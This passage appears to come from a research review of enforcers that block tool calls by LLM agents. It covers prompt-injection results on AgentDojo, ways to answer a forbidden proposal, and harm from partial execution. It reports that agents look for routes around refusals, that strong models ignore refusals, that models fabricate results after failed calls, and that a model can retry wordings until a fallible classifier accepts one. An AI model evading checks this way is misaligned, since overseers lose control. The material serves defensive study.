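Ray then tested an agent built on a small 7-billion-parameter model on 949 AgentDojo episodes containing planted instructions. Ray ran each episode with no enforcer, with a strict enforcer, and with a lenient one.

| Enforcer | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
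| Lenient (7-billion-parameter judge) | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict enforcer prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The harm to the agent's work is clearest in the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without an enforcer. The strict enforcer blocked 85% of calls in those tasks, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient enforcer did little harm to the agent's work, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

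In a separate rerun of 389 episodes, Ray compared each episode with and without an enforcer. 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict enforcer, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient enforcer, the counts were 29 and 22, so it seems to have enabled nearly as many attacks as it stopped.

Ray takes the attacks that occurred only with an enforcer as proof that blocking redirected the agent. That is likely for some of them, but the agent's behaviour also varied between runs. Without an enforcer, 45 attacks succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the second, on the same 389 episodes. Repeated runs without an enforcer would show how many of the 5 and the 22 attacks are ordinary variation.

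Good scores on fixed cases also didn't predict good results on agent tasks. Gemma-2-9B, which no other judge clearly beat in Ray's earlier comparison, blocked up to 35% of calls in the banking tasks. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%. Ray recommends that developers report whether the agent can see a block and run the same tasks with and without the enforcer.

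### Ways to respond to a forbidden proposal

| Response | What the agent receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | nothing, because the run ends | the task may stop halfway |
| Refuse silently | an empty or normal-looking result | the agent continues from a false premise |
| Refuse with a reason | the broken rule, and perhaps how to comply | the agent may look for a way around the rule |
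| Substitute another action | the result of a different action | the user may not want the replacement |
| Ask a person | a delay, then a decision | the person may approve without reading |

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how much it matters whether an agent is told why its call was denied. They wrote their enforcer's rules as programs in Lean, a language that also supports computer-checked proofs, and proved that the enforcer's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. They tested five Qwen models on 278 simulated customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. A bare denial told the agent only that the call had not run, while a denial with feedback also included the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

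| | No enforcer | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that later went through properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Bare denials clearly lowered task completion. With feedback, the loss was small enough to be chance, but the two-point difference between the two kinds of denial could also be chance. The evidence about the agents' behaviour is firmer. Agents immediately repeated the same call and were refused again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of denials with feedback. Feedback also raised the share of blocked actions that later went through properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share was still low because a better message can't help when the agent has no permitted way to do what it proposed.

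Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what the agent would have had to do next. The last column gives the response that seems to suit each case.

| What the agent needed to do | Denials | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools | 534 | a reason that names the right tools |
| Take an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | a reason that names the step |
| Change an argument | 252 | a reason or a substitute |
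| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | a notice saying so |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 | a question to the customer |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | a final refusal |

A standard refusal therefore suits few of these cases. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) found that when a permission was missing, agents told only the cause gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. The instruction "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), by contrast, treats a permission denial as something the agent can't fix, so the agent should stop and tell the user. Both can be right, because an expired login has a legitimate repair, whereas an assistant that R1 has stopped from emailing an outsider should not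 look for another route.

Silent refusal comes closest to the classical idea that a blocked action never happened, but it leaves the agent with a false record. If a blocked `read_file` call on a salary file returns an empty file, the agent may report that there are no salaries. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that almost all the variation in how models handled failed calls depended on whether the result indicated that the call had failed.

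Explicit refusals work better on some models than on others. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to some questions from a search index and had the search tool refuse instead of returning irrelevant passages. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it didn't know 16% of the time with ordinary search results, 25% after a bare refusal and 34% after a refusal with an explanation. It did so 70% of the time when the message also suggested answering "unknown" or trying another query. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the refusals and answered from memory. Search-R1, a model trained to search, often reported findings that no search had returned. These refusals concerned missing information, not permission, but they show that an agent can try to work around a refusal.

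The designer of a harness also has to decide what to keep in the prompt after an action is blocked. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how recording a failed call affected the next choice of six small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible calls, their average probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the harness recorded the failure. Most of the increase came from the text of the failed call, which the models tended to copy, and an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

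In these models, deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the prompt that had produced the call. Deletion was the surest way to get the same proposal again. A short description of the failure, without the original call, was much better at preventing repetition. Larger models may well copy less, so the sizes of these effects shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

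Substitution does not rely on the model to find the correction. After the experiment, Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for small changes that would make a denied call acceptable. It found one, with a proof, for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values. In 64 of them, the change was to refund the order's original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, but in 22 cases an agent later made the corrected call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the corrections were sensible, though the agents that found them may have been doing better anyway.

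When an enforcer substitutes another action for the agent's own, the agent's record must show the substitution, whether the substitute comes from a proof or from a trained fallback policy. If the enforcer pays Ana 200 instead of 250 and the harness reports only "success", the assistant will tell her the wrong amount.

Asking a person works in theory if the person always gives a safe answer, but Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic data cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most of those prompts may concern harmless actions, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also describes people no longer paying close attention.

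Claude Code combines several of these responses. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules can deny a call or send it to the user before the classifier checks it. When the classifier blocks a call, the model is told to find a safer approach. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* reports that the user gets a prompt after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Delaying the prompt means fewer interruptions for the user, but it gives the model several attempts to find a wording that a fallible classifier accepts.

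### When blocking helps the task and when it hurts

Blocking can raise task completion when the forbidden action would have ruined the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* studies an airline's customer service system whose tools accept almost any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels a non-refundable booking against the airline's policy. No error appears, and the agent reports success. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent like this.

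Task completion rose from 29.6% to 42.0% when the researchers added four simple checks that compare a proposed change with the database and the airline's policy. A larger repeat on the same tasks gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although that result rests on fewer runs.

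Nearly all the benefit came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The check on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Both checks were deterministic code, so determinism alone does not make a check accurate.

In retail, similar checks added no benefit because the tools already refuse most forbidden requests. Completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, and a faulty check had blocked some corrected retries. Sankar and colleagues found the same pattern with different models. With feedback, their enforcer lowered retail completion by 7.9 percentage points but raised it by about 2.5 points in air travel and telecoms. One of their retail rules was stricter than the shop's policy and stopped 158 calls, which probably explains part of the loss.

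Checking an agent's actions can improve its results by stopping bad actions, by making the model reconsider, and by giving it information in the reason for a refusal. *Think Before You Act* (2026) separated these effects with a placebo that sent back every proposed database change once, right or wrong. For GPT-4.1, the placebo raised the share of airline tasks completed in all three attempts only from 26% to 28%, while the real checks raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, the placebo raised it from 32% to 42%, as much as the real checks did. After two refusals, the paper's checking system executes the next proposal unchecked, so it can't guarantee that a rule holds.

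Blocking reduces task completion most when the task needs the forbidden kind of action. In another test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of attacks made directly through the user's request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at 75%.

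Blocking an action can also be correct without helping the agent complete its task. In one airline task, the agent kept proposing changes that the checks blocked, and it failed all five attempts. The checks protected the database, but the agent never found a plan that complied.

### Stopping halfway through

A block may come after the agent has already done part of the work. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to replace the caterer for Friday's lunch. The assistant plans four steps:

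1. Email the old caterer to cancel.
2. Tell the staff that Ben will provide lunch.
3. Pay Ben's deposit of 600.
4. Send Ben the number of guests.

R2 limits payments to 500 per recipient per day, so the enforcer blocks the third step.

| What the enforcer allows | Is R2 satisfied? | What happens on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| None of the steps | yes | the old caterer brings lunch |
| All four steps | no | Ben brings lunch |
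| Everything except the payment | yes | probably nobody brings lunch |

The enforcer has met the theory's requirements. If a trace complies with a safety property, so does every beginning of that trace, so stopping early never breaks the policy. But a partly completed task can be harmful even when the complete task isn't. Here, the first two steps make sense only if the third follows, and neither soundness nor transparency measures the harm of doing them without it.

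An early block can also make later steps fail. When Sankar and colleagues tested medical tasks, the enforcer blocked the patient's registration, and most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. Agents completed 1,918 ordinary cases only without the enforcer, and in 992 of those, this block was the first intervention.

The assistant could try to undo the cancellation by emailing the old caterer. But the enforcer has to check that email too, and R1 would block it if the assistant had opened a confidential file after sending the cancellation. A compensating action can also fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. Few systems provide a rollback mechanism. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

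### What to approve as one unit

The lunch example suggests that the enforcer should approve steps together when stopping partway would leave the company worse off than not starting. If the enforcer receives all four steps in advance, it can find the 600 deposit and refuse the plan before the assistant cancels anything. Staging achieves something similar by holding back the steps' effects, where the outside services allow it.

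The assistant may not know the deposit until Ben replies, so it can't always submit a complete plan. In that case, the company can divide the task at points where it could accept the assistant stopping. Asking Ben for a quote is a safe place to stop because the old caterer is still coming. Stopping isn't safe if the assistant has only cancelled the old caterer, so the cancellation belongs in the same unit as the deposit and should come after it. *Atomix* uses units of about this size, each covering a phase of the agent's work rather than one call or an entire long workflow.

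Making the unit too large also causes problems. If one refusal cancels the whole unit, a single false alarm cancels a compliant one, and false alarms add up over many calls as they do over a long session. A person asked to approve 200 steps at once is also unlikely to read them all.

The enforcer must still check each call in an approved group, because the model may depart from its plan. In *LEANGUARD*, a customer's confirmation covers one exact action, with its arguments and the current state of the data, and works only once. An approval for the lunch plan could similarly list the recipients, amounts and order of the four steps, and lapse if the assistant proposed anything else. It could also include permission to rebook the old caterer, so the enforcer wouldn't block that repair if Ben's bank rejected the payment.
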